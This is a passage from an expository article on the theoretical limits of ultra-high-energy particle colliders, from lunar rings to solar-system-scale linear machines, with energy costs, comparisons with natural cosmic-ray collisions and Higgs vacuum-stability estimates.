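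Physicists have also studied colliders for muons, which are like electrons but about 200 times heavier. Zimmermann sketches a 14 TeV version in the LHC's tunnel and a 100 TeV version in the Future Circular Collider's. A muon has no parts, so all its energy is available in a collision, whereas each quark or gluon in a proton has only a share of the proton's energy. In a 775 TeV proton collision, two constituents meet at 100 TeV if each has about 13 percent of its proton's energy. If the 1991 cosmic ray was a proton, it could easily have made such a collision. If it was an iron nucleus, each constituent would have needed nearly all the energy of its nucleon, which is very rare.

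Nobody has built a muon collider. Muons decay, and the neutrinos they release become a radiation hazard where they emerge from the ground. Beacham and Zimmermann say this limits machines on Earth to a few tens of TeV. The larger of the two muon designs would exceed that limit. A collider on the Moon or in space would avoid the problem.

### The limit on rings

The Hillas criterion applies to machines as well. For a proton in a ring of radius r with magnetic field B, it gives a maximum energy of

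E (GeV) ≈ 0.3 × B (tesla) × r (metres).

A ring of the Moon's radius with 20-tesla magnets all the way round could accelerate each proton to about 10⁷ GeV. Beacham and Zimmermann's figure is 7 × 10⁶ GeV because the magnets in their design would fill only two-thirds of the ring.

Synchrotron radiation also limits rings. In each turn a proton loses

ΔE = (4πα/3) × ħc × γ⁴/r,

where α is about 1/137 and γ is the proton's energy divided by its rest energy. At a fixed radius, doubling the energy multiplies the loss by 16. An LHC proton loses about 7,000 eV in each turn, a billionth of its energy. A proton in the lunar ring would lose 1.7 × 10¹³ eV, or 0.24 percent, and replacing this for a whole beam would take nearly half as much power as humanity used in 2019.

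A ring becomes impractical when a proton loses its whole energy in a single turn. Setting ΔE equal to E gives a maximum energy that grows only as the cube root of the radius, so doubling the energy takes a ring with eight times the radius. The table compares this limit with the limit from 20-tesla magnets. The figures come only from the two formulas and leave out every other difficulty. One astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres.

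| Radius of ring | Limit per proton from 20-tesla magnets | Limit per proton from radiation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,738 km (the Moon) | 10⁷ GeV | 6 × 10⁷ GeV |
| 24,000 km | 1.5 × 10⁸ GeV | 1.5 × 10⁸ GeV |
| 1 AU | 9 × 10¹¹ GeV | 3 × 10⁹ GeV |
| 50 AU | 4 × 10¹³ GeV | 10¹⁰ GeV |
| 10²⁶ metres (visible universe) | 6 × 10²⁶ GeV | 2 × 10¹⁴ GeV |

Magnet strength is the main limit on proton energy in rings up to about four times the Earth's radius. In larger rings, the main limit is the energy protons lose to radiation, and stronger magnets no longer help. A ring 100 AU across would enclose Neptune's orbit, but its protons would reach only about 10¹⁰ GeV each, for a √s of 2 × 10¹⁰ GeV. That is about twice the Higgs instability scale and a fifth of the energy of the most violent natural collisions. The ring would need a magnetic field of only 44 gauss, weaker than a fridge magnet's.

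A builder could exceed this limit by lining the whole ring with accelerating equipment to replace the lost energy continuously. If an electric field of 100 million volts per metre pushed the protons all the way round, they would level off at about 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV and radiate a hundred times their own energy in each turn. A field a thousand times stronger would raise their energy to about 3 × 10¹¹ GeV. A ring of this size could therefore slightly exceed the natural record, but it would use an enormous amount of energy.

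Lighter particles would reach much lower energies, because the maximum energy is proportional to the particle's mass to the 4/3 power. Electrons in a ring 100 AU across would reach only about 4 × 10⁵ GeV, less than protons in the lunar collider. Muons would reach 5 × 10⁸ GeV by the same formula. At that energy, relativity would stretch a muon's average life to about three hours, but one turn would take 44 hours.

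Zimmermann lists some ways to reduce synchrotron radiation. A perfectly steady loop of current does not radiate, so a very smooth or crystal-like beam should radiate less. A narrow metal beam pipe also suppresses long wavelengths. Neither method would help much in a ring 100 AU across, because protons of 10¹⁰ GeV would radiate mostly at wavelengths around 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres. To cancel such short waves, the protons would have to be closer together than their own width. By Zimmermann's formula, a pipe would have to be about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide to block them.

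### Straight machines

A particle moving in a straight line loses hardly any energy to radiation. In a linear collider, two accelerators face each other, and √s equals the accelerating field multiplied by their combined length. Brooks (2018), in *Potential and Issues for Future Accelerators and Ultimate Colliders*, lists the fields that existing and imagined devices could supply. The last two columns of the table, calculated from his list, give the √s of a collider with two 50 AU arms and the combined length needed to reach the Planck energy.

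| Accelerating field | Source | √s with 100 AU | Length for the Planck energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ V/m | best conventional equipment | 1.5 × 10¹² GeV | 13,000 light years |
| 10¹¹ V/m | strongest laser-plasma structures | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ GeV | 13 light years |
| 2 × 10¹² V/m | proposed plasma structures driven by fibre lasers | 3 × 10¹⁶ GeV | 41,000 AU |
| 10¹⁵ V/m | peak field of the ELI-NP laser in Romania | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ GeV | 82 AU |
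| 1.3 × 10¹⁸ V/m | Schwinger field | 2 × 10²² GeV | 0.06 AU |

At 10⁸ volts per metre, the 100 AU collider would reach 15 times the energy of the most energetic natural collisions and half the energy of the critical Higgs bubble. At 10¹¹ volts per metre, it would reach about 500 times the bubble's energy, although forming a bubble also requires the right arrangement of particles. Much smaller machines could exceed the natural record, a √s of about 10¹¹ GeV. Matching it would take a collider 6.7 AU long at the lower field, or a million kilometres long, less than three times the distance to the Moon, at the higher field.

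The higher field comes from plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost electrons. A laser pulse or a bunch of particles passing through it pushes the electrons aside and leaves a wake with a strong electric field, which can accelerate trailing particles. Each stage is short, so a long machine would need many in a row, and the gaps between them would lower the average field. Zimmermann adds that a plasma collider still needs large improvements in cost and performance. The figure of 10¹⁵ GeV therefore assumes that technology demonstrated over short distances works across a planetary system, whereas the figure of 10¹² GeV assumes only a very large amount of conventional equipment.

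The path would also have to be extremely straight, because a beam loses energy to radiation when it wobbles from side to side. If each wobble were 1,000 kilometres long, the synchrotron formula implies that this loss would cancel the acceleration once the beam strayed by more than about a fiftieth of a millimetre in the 10¹² GeV machine, or about half a nanometre (a few atoms' width) in the 10¹⁵ GeV machine. Brooks notes that the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory already steadies its equipment to 2 × 10⁻¹³ metres, but LIGO's arms are only a few kilometres long. A builder would need this kind of control over 100 AU, with the Sun's gravity constantly pulling the components out of line.

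### The strongest usable fields

Ordinary matter cannot withstand an electric field much stronger than the one that holds its electrons in place. Casher and Nussinov, in *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?*, put the limit at about one volt across an atom, or 10¹⁰ volts per metre. A stronger field strips electrons from the surface and destroys the equipment. Plasma can sustain stronger fields because its atoms are already ionized.

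The material containing a magnetic field must also withstand the field's pressure. Casher and Nussinov estimate that no material could survive more than about 10 million atmospheres, which corresponds to a field of roughly 1.6 × 10⁷ gauss. Lacki uses a higher limit of 10⁹ gauss, the field at which atoms themselves deform. The pressure at that field would be about 4,000 times Casher and Nussinov's maximum, so the magnets would probably burst well before reaching it.

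Above the Schwinger field of 1.3 × 10¹⁸ volts per metre, empty space breaks down. In quantum theory, pairs of electrons and positrons constantly appear and vanish. At the Schwinger field, an electron gains energy equal to its rest energy over the distance that such a pair typically separates, so the pair can become permanent. The new particles then drain energy from the field. Brooks points out that an alpha particle bouncing off a gold nucleus passes through a stronger field, about 5 × 10¹⁹ volts per metre, but only in a region the size of a nucleus. A machine would have to maintain its field over a much larger distance.

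A magnetic field has no such limit. Lacki gives the magnetic equivalent of the Schwinger field as 4.4 × 10¹³ gauss and notes that magnetars exceed it. A suitable magnetic field might also stabilize a stronger electric field. Zimmermann mentions speculative ways to accelerate particles beyond the Schwinger limit, including a "quantum plasma accelerator", but none is a worked-out design.

### Sizes proposed for a Planck-energy machine

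The difficulty in reaching the Planck energy is giving that much energy to one particle. Brooks calculates that the LHC's two beams stored a third of it in 2017, but spread over about 6 × 10¹⁴ protons.

In Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe*, the astrophysicist Avi Loeb estimates that a linear collider built with existing technology would have to be 10,000 light years long. *Destroying the universe* gives a similar length for muons, somewhat less than the radius of the Milky Way. Loeb thinks plasma acceleration could shorten the machine by a factor of 10,000, to about the size of the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the Sun. This would need a field of around 10¹² volts per metre along the whole length, ten times the strongest laser-plasma field in Brooks's list.

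Lacki calculates a minimum length of 9.3 million kilometres, about 13 times the Sun's radius, for a machine that operates at the Schwinger field. Brooks rounds the field down to 10¹⁸ volts per metre and gets 12.2 million kilometres. Zimmermann gives about 10 million kilometres and quotes a judgement from the 1990s that such a collider is "not an inconceivable task for an advanced technological society". A machine of this length would fit well inside Mercury's orbit, but no solid structure could produce its fields. The ELI-NP laser's peak field is about a thousandth of the Schwinger field, but it is useful only as a comparison, because light's electric field points across the beam and is this strong only at a tiny focus.

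A magnetic ring with Lacki's field of 10⁹ gauss would be several thousand AU wide. With Casher and Nussinov's pressure limit, it would be nearly three light years wide. These sizes account only for bending the beam, and synchrotron radiation rules out both rings. *Some Speculations on the Ultimate Planck Energy* calculates that even in a ring as large as the visible universe, a proton with the Planck energy would lose all of it in 10⁻¹⁴ of a turn. Zimmermann's paper and *Colliders or Bust* (2022) suggest that a circular Planck collider at the Schwinger field would fit in the solar system. That would require suppressing almost all the radiation, and the known methods fail at much lower energies.

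### The argument that no device can reach it

Casher and Nussinov think the laws of physics may prevent any device from giving a single elementary particle the Planck energy. They consider many kinds of accelerator and argue that each would break, collapse into a black hole, need impossible precision or have to be larger than the universe.

Their linear machine uses the strongest field that matter can withstand and is about 100 light years long. A proton near the Planck energy would have an electric field intense enough to create electron-positron pairs in the walls of its pipe. To keep this from draining the proton's energy, the pipe would need to be at least 1,000 kilometres wide, with walls about as thick, giving it a mass of more than 20,000 Suns. An open structure in space might need less material, but its equipment would still have to stay hundreds of kilometres from the beam.

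Steering would be even harder. Casher and Nussinov find that the proton could stray from its line by only about a tenth of an atom's width in each 1,000 kilometres. The machine could not correct the path by measuring the proton and sending a signal ahead, because the proton would be travelling almost as fast as the signal. Even over the full length of the machine, the signal would gain so little on the proton that a device moving at the speed of light could shift by only 10⁻¹⁸ centimetres before the proton arrived. This is a strong objection to steering by feedback, though a machine that was accurate enough from the start would not need it.

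They also considered pushing a particle with laser light. As the particle approaches the speed of light, the light behind it catches up ever more slowly, so the energy grows only as the cube root of the distance. If the laser's electric field equals the Schwinger field, their formula gives an electron about 10⁵ GeV over 100 AU and 2 × 10⁹ GeV across the visible universe.

Casher and Nussinov consider using relativity to get round all these limits, but reject the idea because they think large amounts of matter cannot reach the necessary speeds. Energy depends on the observer's motion, so an accelerator that is itself moving very fast will produce more energetic particles as seen from outside. They imagine 19 accelerators nested inside one another, each giving everything inside it a boost of only about ten. The innermost proton would exceed the Planck energy. But they estimate that even a rocket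 that turned its fuel entirely into light would need a starting mass of about 10¹⁷ Suns to raise a 100-kilogram laboratory to ten times its rest energy.

That estimate is far too high. The relativistic rocket equation, which follows from conservation of energy and momentum, gives a starting mass of only about 20 times the laboratory's, or two tonnes. With a lower exhaust speed of a tenth of the speed of light, the ratio rises to about 10¹³ and the starting mass to 10¹⁵ kilograms, about the mass of an asteroid ten kilometres across. That is not an impossible amount of fuel for a civilization that can build across a solar system.

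Lacki rejects the same assumption, citing gamma-ray bursts, whose outflows move even faster and boost the particles accelerated within them. The fastest flows boost a particle's energy by a factor of up to about 2,000, so it would need about 6 × 10²⁴ eV within the flow to have the Planck energy as seen from outside. Lacki concludes that reaching the Planck energy is allowed in principle, though extremely difficult. His reply refutes the claim that bulk matter can never move so fast, but it doesn't show that a working machine could, since the matter in a gamma-ray burst is hot gas.

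Casher and Nussinov also considered accelerators that exist only briefly, in which each stage passes its energy to fewer particles and then disappears. Because some energy must escape as waste heat at every stage, they calculate that the process must begin with at least (E_max/E₀)² particles, where E₀ is the starting energy of each particle and E_max is the final energy. Reaching the Planck energy from 1 GeV would require about 10³⁸ particles, with a total energy equal to about a minute of the Sun's output. A star-powered civilization could supply that energy, but Casher and Nussinov could not think of a mechanical or electromagnetic way to concentrate it like this.

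Casher and Nussinov end with a conjecture that would also rule out much less ambitious machines. They suggest that reaching a given γ takes a time of at least γ³/E₀ in units where ħ is 1, with E₀ some ordinary energy such as the 1 GeV of a proton at rest. For a proton crossing 100 AU, this would allow only about 4 × 10⁹ GeV, even less than the limit for a ring of that size. The conjecture has a firm basis for machines that push particles with streams of light. They say the case is less clear for machines with electric fields prepared in advance, such as linear accelerators, and extend the rule to these only as a speculation. No known law prevents a straight machine from exceeding the conjectured limit, so the figures of 10¹² and 10¹⁵ GeV are more credible than the conjecture.

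### Ceilings from gravity

Gravity limits accelerators because a field contains energy and energy has weight. If a strong field fills a large enough region, the whole region collapses into a black hole. The field's energy grows as B²R³ for a region of size R, and collapse occurs when this exceeds about Rc⁴/G. In the units Lacki uses, the greatest possible value of BR is therefore about c²/√G. The most energy that a particle with the electron's charge e can gain is eBR, so

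E_max ≈ ec²/√G = √α × E_Planck ≈ 10²⁷ eV,

or 10¹⁸ GeV. The size of the region cancels out, because a machine twice as large can have only half the field. The ceiling is about a twelfth of the Planck energy.

Kardashev (1995) obtained this ceiling in *Cosmic Supercollider* for a giant black hole surrounded by the strongest magnetic field that gravity permits, about 2 × 10¹⁰ gauss at a billion solar masses. Manao, Resconi and colleagues (2026) derive it again in *Exploring Cosmic Rays from Gravity-Limited Acceleration at Supermassive Black Holes*, then account for the energy that particles radiate as they follow curved field lines, which cuts the maximum for protons to about 10²¹ eV. They do not expect real black holes to have steady fields anywhere near the gravitational limit.

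Thompson and Lacki (2011), in *Upper Bound on the Energy of Particles and Their Secondary Neutrinos*, found lower ceilings for shock waves, which many physicists think accelerate cosmic rays. They assumed that no astronomical object can be brighter than c⁵/G, about 3.6 × 10⁵² watts, equivalent to radiating away a body's whole mass in the time light takes to cross a black hole of that mass. Greater power gives a stronger magnetic field, which confines particles better but increases their synchrotron losses. Balancing these effects gives an absolute maximum of about 10²⁴ eV for protons in an outflow that spreads in all directions, and about 10²³ eV if its brightness varies over the roughly 10,000 seconds that light takes to cross the largest black holes. Both limits are theoretical extremes, far above the 10²¹ eV that real objects probably reach.

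A linear collider 100 AU long, with the strongest plasma fields, would give each proton about 7 × 10²³ eV. That energy would match what the most extreme shock allowed by physics could produce, and would be several hundred times the likely natural maximum. Thompson and Lacki's limits do not apply because the collider's particles would not circle in a magnetic field.

Thompson and Lacki's ceiling rises to 10²⁷ eV, the same as Kardashev's, if the outflow is a beam no wider than a coin seen from 20 kilometres away. They consider such a narrow beam unlikely for any natural source, but an engineer could choose to make one. Lacki points out that the gravitational ceiling assumes a field that fills a sphere, and that a field in a thin tube might avoid collapse, though it could be unstable.

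A sphere filled with the Schwinger field and large enough to give a particle the Planck energy would lie well inside its own black-hole radius. Calculation suggests that confining the field to a tube would avoid this problem. In a tube one metre in radius and 9.3 million kilometres long, the field's energy would be equivalent to a mass of about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, comparable to a large asteroid, so gravity would not be an obstacle. That much energy is about 18 years of the Sun's output, and the builder would still need a way to maintain a field that no material can contain.

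Lacki also suggests using elementary particles with a larger charge, if any exist, or setting the whole accelerator moving. Heavy nuclei do not solve the problem, because their extra charge comes with extra nucleons that share the energy. Moving the accelerator would help only at extreme speeds. If the two arms of the 10¹⁵ GeV collider moved towards each other, each would need about 4,000 times its rest energy for their particles to collide at the Planck energy. Even the outflows of gamma-ray bursts reach only about a quarter of that ratio.

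## Power and event rates: when a machine would outnumber nature

If cosmic rays fill space evenly, a proton collider at 10¹¹ GeV running on the Sun's whole output could match the estimated number of collisions nature has produced at that energy in under an hour. If cosmic rays are concentrated at their sources by a factor of 10²⁰, the same machine would never match nature's total. Both estimates depend on how much energy the collider needs per useful event.

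### Why useful collisions become rare

A particle's quantum wavelength is inversely proportional to its energy, and a process that uses all the energy of both particles usually requires them to come within about a wavelength of each other. The cross section therefore falls as 1/E².

To compensate, builders must raise the particle luminosity. Shiltsev (2023), in *Ultimate Colliders*, gives the standard formula for beams that travel in bunches:

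L = f n N²/(4πw₁w₂).

Here n is the number of bunches in each beam, N is the number of particles in each bunch, f is how often the bunches meet, and w₁ and w₂ are the beam's widths in the two directions across its path. The LHC reaches a particle luminosity of about 2 × 10³⁴ per square centimetre per second. At that luminosity, a process with a cross section of 6 × 10⁻³⁹ square centimetres happens about 1,200 times in a year of running. Ordinary proton collisions outnumber these events by more than 10¹³ to one.

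Since the 1960s, builders have raised colliders' particle luminosity more than a millionfold while also raising their energy. *High energy particle colliders* (2012) argues that this cannot continue, because at a fixed beam power the particle luminosity of very energetic machines falls with energy E as 1/E². In *Ultimate Limit of Future Colliders* (2022), the heaviest particle a proton collider can make scales with energy and particle luminosity L as E^(2/3) L^(1/6). Raising the particle luminosity a millionfold therefore helps as much as raising the energy about thirtyfold. The 2012 paper assumes a practical limit of 16 megawatts per beam. The Sun's output is about 10¹⁹ times the power of two such beams.

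### The energy cost of one event

Lacki estimates the least energy a builder must spend from the collisions that produce nothing of interest.

1. If the wanted process has cross section σ_wanted and all collisions together have cross section σ_any, the beams undergo about σ_any/σ_wanted collisions for each wanted event.
2. Each collision uses up a fraction κ of the energy E.
3. The energy needed for n events is therefore at least nκE × σ_any/σ_wanted.

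For protons at the Planck energy, σ_any is about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres and σ_wanted is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶⁵, so only about one collision in 6 × 10⁴⁰ is useful. Lacki takes κ to be 0.1. Since the Planck energy is 2 × 10⁹ joules, one event costs about 10⁴⁹ joules, or 10⁵⁶ ergs. At lower energies each collision uses less energy, and the wanted process is also less rare, by a factor of E². The cost of one event is therefore roughly

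10⁵⁶ erg × (E/E_Planck)³.

Lacki makes the same estimate for other beams at the Planck energy. The last column of the table converts his figures into the time a machine would need using the Sun's entire power output.

| Colliding beams | Cross section for wasteful collisions (cm²) | Energy for one event, in solar masses | Time at the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proton and proton | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 70 | 10¹⁵ years |
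| Electron and electron or positron | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 50 | 7 × 10¹⁴ years |
| Muon and muon or antimuon | 10⁻²⁴ | 30 | 5 × 10¹⁴ years |
| Proton and photon | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.2 | 3 × 10¹² years |
| Proton and neutrino | 6 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.002 | 3 × 10¹⁰ years |
| Photon and photon | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.0007 | 10¹⁰ years |
| Neutrino and antineutrino | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 100,000 years |
| Neutrino and neutrino | 7 × 10⁻³⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 30,000 years |

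Protons waste the most energy because they are large and interact through the strong nuclear force. Their cross section for ordinary collisions grows slowly with energy, while the cross section for the wanted collisions shrinks. Lacki adds that the energy needed is even higher than this suggests, because even if two protons collided at the Planck energy, their constituents would very rarely collide at that energy.

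Neutrinos waste the least energy because they interact only through the weak force and gravity. But they have no electric charge, so electric fields can't accelerate them and magnets can't focus them. A builder would have to make them from other particles that already had the required energy, and the table leaves out the energy this would take.

The figures for electrons and muons may be much too high. They assume that each wasteful collision takes a tenth of the energy, but these collisions mostly create electron-positron pairs, which need not take much. Lacki notes that in a related process, where a very energetic electron strikes a background photon and makes a pair, the electron loses less than a ten-millionth of its energy.

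### What the Sun's output would buy

In one year the Sun emits 1.2 × 10⁴¹ ergs. Setting this equal to the energy needed for one proton event gives (E/E_Planck)³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so E is about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ GeV. Because the energy needed grows as the cube of E, running a machine longer or giving it more power raises E only slowly. A million years of solar output raises it a hundredfold, to 1.3 × 10¹⁶ GeV. *Destroying the universe* concludes that collisions at the Planck energy seem to need engineering on the scale of a galaxy. By Lacki's formula, even a galaxy emitting as much as ten billion Suns could power only one such proton event every 100,000 years.

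At 10¹¹ GeV, one event takes about 5.5 × 10³¹ ergs. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10³³ ergs a second, enough for 70 events. An estimate like Hut and Rees's, using Strumia's inputs, gives 14,000 natural collisions at this energy. The figure of 70 uses Lacki's cross section, which is 4π times Strumia's. With Strumia's cross section for both, the machine makes 5.6 events a second and passes nature's total in about 40 minutes.

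At a fixed power, the machine's event rate falls as the cube of the energy, while nature's total falls as the sixth power. The ratio of the machine's rate to nature's total therefore grows as the cube of the energy.

| √s | Machine's rate at the Sun's output | Nature's total, rays spread evenly | Time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ GeV | 6 million a second | 10¹⁶ | 80 years |
| 10¹⁰ GeV | 5,600 a second | 10¹⁰ | one month |
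| 10¹¹ GeV | 5.6 a second | 14,000 | 40 minutes |
| 10¹² GeV | one every 3 minutes | 0.01 | first event |
| 3 × 10¹² GeV | one every 80 minutes | 0.00002 | first event |

These times assume proton collisions in both nature and the machine, so the loss from sharing energy among constituents affects both equally. If the most energetic cosmic rays are nuclei, nature's totals are lower and the machine overtakes them sooner. The formula for the machine's energy use also slightly overstates the waste at these energies, because the ordinary proton cross section at 10¹¹ GeV is about a third of its value at the Planck energy.

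The assumption that the builder can keep using each proton until it collides is more doubtful. Protons in a straight accelerator get only one pass. If each bunch held 10¹¹ protons, about as many as an LHC bunch, and were a micrometre wide, fewer than one proton in a million would collide. Unless the builder recovered the energy of the protons that missed, matching nature at 10¹¹ GeV would take about 600 years. To make most of the protons collide, the builder would have to squeeze each bunch to a width of about a nanometre.

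Crowding at the sources could reverse the result. A clustering factor of 10²⁰ would raise nature's total at 10¹¹ GeV to 1.4 × 10²⁴ collisions, and the machine would need 8 × 10¹⁵ years to match it, more than a million times the Sun's remaining life. The machine could exceed nature's total within that life only if the clustering factor were below about 6 × 10¹³. A civilization with one such machine at each of the galaxy's 10¹¹ stars could match the larger total in about 80,000 years. Above about 2 × 10¹² GeV, however, nature has probably made no collisions, so crowding would not raise its total.

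Power also matters at energies that cosmic rays reach easily. If each collision used the full energy of both protons, the Sun's output could power 1.7 × 10³² collisions a second at 14 TeV. That is nearly 10¹⁵ LHC programmes a second, about 30 times the rate Ellis and colleagues estimate for all the stars in the visible universe. Matching the 10³¹ programmes nature has already completed would still take about 400 million years. At 140 TeV, where the natural total is 10,000 times smaller, it would take about 400,000 years.

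### What a count of safe trials can limit

The rule of 3/n limits a machine's risk to about 3M/n only while its number of collisions, M, is much smaller than nature's, n. If p is the chance of a catastrophe in each collision, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^M. For any M, the 95 percent limit is therefore about

1 − e^(−3M/n).

A best guess would be lower than an upper limit, but it requires assuming something about p before looking at the record. Suppose every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After n safe trials, the chance that the next M are also safe is the average of (1 − p)^(n+M) divided by the average of (1 − p)^n, which equals (n + 1)/(n + M + 1). The chance of a catastrophe among those M trials is then M/(n + M + 1).

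| Machine's collisions as a fraction of nature's | Upper limit on the risk | Risk if every p was equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 3% | 1% |
| 1/10 | 26% | 9% |
| Equal | 95% | 50% |
| 10 times | nearly 100% | 91% |

Neither column predicts that a machine would be dangerous. The starting assumption in the last column is very pessimistic, since it makes a one-in-two chance per collision as plausible as one in a trillion. Theory may give good reasons to think p is far smaller than 3/n, as Strumia's calculation does for collisions of a few particles. But once a machine produces more collisions than nature has, confidence in its safety has to come from theory.

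The limit depends heavily on the clustering factor. If a builder accepts a one-in-a-million risk, 14,000 natural collisions would justify only 0.005 machine collisions, which means none. With 1.4 × 10²⁴ natural collisions, the limit rises to nearly 5 × 10¹⁷, enough for more than two billion years of running at 10¹¹ GeV. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer to the truth.

Starting slowly would not solve the problem, because if p is the same throughout, the overall risk depends only on the total number of collisions. Each safe run adds to the record, so an operator could keep every new run to a hundredth of all the safe collisions so far, and the upper limit on the risk of each run would be 3 percent. Starting from 14,000, it would take about 950 such runs to reach the number of collisions the machine could make in a year at full power.

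### The quantum limit on particle luminosity

A builder could also get more events by aiming better. Quantum mechanics limits how closely a particle can be confined: the smaller the region, the wider the spread in its momentum. Confining its arrival to a shorter time likewise widens the spread in its energy. Two fermions (particles such as electrons, muons and quarks) of the same kind cannot occupy the same state, so extra particles cannot get round the limit by sharing it. Strumia combines these rules into a greatest possible particle luminosity of about

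L_max ≈ ΔE (Δp)²,

in units where ħ and the speed of light are 1. ΔE is the spread in energy and Δp is the spread in sideways momentum. Present machines, he remarks, fall about 15 orders of magnitude short. Rough values for the LHC agree: an energy spread of 0.8 GeV and a sideways spread of 0.2 GeV allow about 10⁵⁰ per square centimetre per second, some 6 × 10¹⁵ times what the machine achieves.

The proton machine at 10¹¹ GeV would need 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, about the limit for beams with the LHC's spreads. If the spreads grew in proportion to the energy, the limit would be more than 10²⁰ times higher. Quantum mechanics therefore doesn't prevent a machine from outnumbering nature.

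Lacki's estimate of the energy needed assumes that particles meet at random in a beam much wider than the target, so it would not apply to elementary particles confined as tightly as quantum mechanics allows. Strumia finds that two such particles react with a probability of about g², where g measures the strength of the force between them. A pair with a combined energy of 10¹¹ GeV carries only 16 joules, so the Sun's output could supply 2.4 × 10²⁵ pairs a second. Even if only one pair in a hundred reacted, the machine would match the crowded natural total of 1.4 × 10²⁴ in about six seconds. The claim that it never catches up therefore holds only if its builders cannot focus particles this tightly.

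Aiming this precisely is far beyond any known technique. The particles would have to meet within about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, whereas LIGO, as Brooks notes, has measured changes in length of about 10⁻¹⁸ metres. Precise aim would not help with protons, because they have a radius of about 10⁻¹⁵ metres and a builder cannot control where the quarks are inside them. For electrons and muons, Brooks describes a limit found by the physicist Katsunobu Oide. The last magnet makes the particles radiate and scatter as it bends them towards the focus, so the spot cannot shrink below a certain size. Brooks suggests accelerating them again after the last magnet, but nobody has shown that this would work at anything like the required precision.

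*The Diffractive Quantum Limits of Particle Colliders* calculates how far the wave nature of particles would blur the focus of the NLC, an earlier proposal for a linear collider. The planned beam was about 5 nanometres high, only about a hundred times the quantum limit for that design. This limit depends on the focusing equipment and the beam energy, and is much less strict than the limit on the particles themselves.

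Unlike fermions, any number of photons can occupy the same state. Brooks sketches a machine that would concentrate 2 × 10¹² photons of 10¹³ GeV each on a single point to reach Planck-scale conditions. Firing once every 14 days, it would use an average of only 2.7 gigawatts, about the output of two or three large power stations. Lacki's proton collider would need the energy equivalent of 70 solar masses for one event because almost all its collisions are wasted. Brooks's machine would waste almost nothing, but it would have to focus its beams to 2 × 10⁻²⁹ metres. Strumia considers photon beams even less realistic than muon beams, since lasers produce photons of only a few electronvolts.

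### Searches for artificial accelerators

Machines as wasteful as Lacki's proton collider should be detectable from far away. He proposes looking for neutrinos above 10²⁴ eV, an energy that no known natural accelerator should reach. Trapping these neutrinos around a machine the size of the solar system would require a shell of more than 10,000 solar masses. Even if the builders trapped everything, the machine would still give off waste heat.

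As of 2015, no search had found such a machine. The limits Lacki compiled imply that steady neutrino sources with the power of ten billion Suns are typically at least 30 to 100 megaparsecs apart, if they shine in all directions. Fewer than one massive galaxy in a hundred could contain such a source. He also points out that the sky is much fainter in radio waves, gamma rays and energetic neutrinos than in starlight and other heat radiation. If even one galaxy in a thousand hosted a civilization that used as much power as a whole galaxy of stars and released 1 percent of it in one of these forms, the sky would be brighter in that form than astronomers observe.

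These limits barely constrain a star-powered civilization. The most sensitive experiment Lacki considers used a Dutch radio telescope to look for flashes from neutrinos hitting the Moon. It could have detected a steady source at the centre of our galaxy only if the source emitted at least 100,000 times the Sun's power in neutrinos of 10²⁶ eV. A machine running on one star would have been far too faint. The observations also lasted only 47 hours, so they would have missed most short bursts. Lacki concludes that every galaxy could contain a proton collider that reaches the Planck energy, provided it runs only in brief bursts.

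A confirmed sighting of a distant machine would be useful evidence about vacuum decay. If astronomers watched one run for a thousand years, they would know that most of those collisions had been harmless, because a bubble from any of them would have arrived soon after the light. They could then add those collisions to the evidence from natural ones, but they have no confirmed sighting.

The lack of sightings of star-powered colliders does not suggest that these machines destroy their builders. A civilization that triggered vacuum decay would not leave a quiet galaxy for astronomers to observe. A more local disaster could explain the lack of sightings, but so could an absence of civilizations, a lack of interest in particle physics, or machines too faint to detect.

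## Collision theory: why the number of particles matters more than their energy

Once a collider produces collisions beyond those known in nature, the case for its safety has to rest on theory. For the Higgs field, theory indicates that two colliding particles would almost never start vacuum decay, however energetic they were. A bubble that can grow is an orderly arrangement of about a thousand Higgs particles, and two particles have practically no chance of forming one when they collide. The danger would come from a machine that brought many particles together in the right state.

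### Is the Higgs vacuum metastable?

The Higgs field can decay only if it has a lower-energy state to decay into. Whether it does depends on λ, which measures how strongly Higgs particles interact with one another. At a large field value h, each unit of volume stores an energy of about λh⁴/4, so the stored energy is negative if λ is. At energies near 200 GeV, λ is about 0.12. Quantum effects of other particles change λ as the field value rises, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, lowers it. If the top quark is heavy enough, λ falls below zero.

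Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, place the boundary between a stable and a metastable vacuum at a top-quark mass of 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV, assuming that the Standard Model holds up to the Planck energy. The vacuum is metastable if the top quark is heavier than this. Zhang (2026), in *Gauge Field Fluctuations Protect the Higgs Vacuum When a Small Universe Begins*, cites 177.7 GeV as the mass above which the vacuum would be too short-lived to be called metastable. The measured mass is well below that.

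Whether the top quark's measured mass is above the lower boundary depends on what physicists mean by "mass". In the most precise measurements, they reconstruct top quarks from their decay products and compare them with a simulation. This gives the value of a parameter in the simulation, and the parameter's exact relation to the mass in the theory is uncertain. Physicists also infer the mass from how often the LHC makes top quarks. The mass found this way has a clearer meaning but a larger error.

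In *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond*, Hiller, Höhne and colleagues (2024) tested three world averages against the boundary, and the first three rows of the table give their results. The last three rows use masses and the boundary from Baer and Barger.

| Source of the top mass | Mass (GeV) | Boundary (GeV) | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay products and simulation | 172.57 ± 0.29 | 171.10 | 5.1, metastable side |
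| Production rates | 172.4 ± 0.7 | 171.10 | 1.9, metastable side |
| Production rates, with another definition of mass | 162.5 (+2.1, −1.5) | 161.4 | 0.7, metastable side |
| Production rates, later average | 172.1 ± 0.6 | 171.53 ± 0.42 | 0.8, metastable side |
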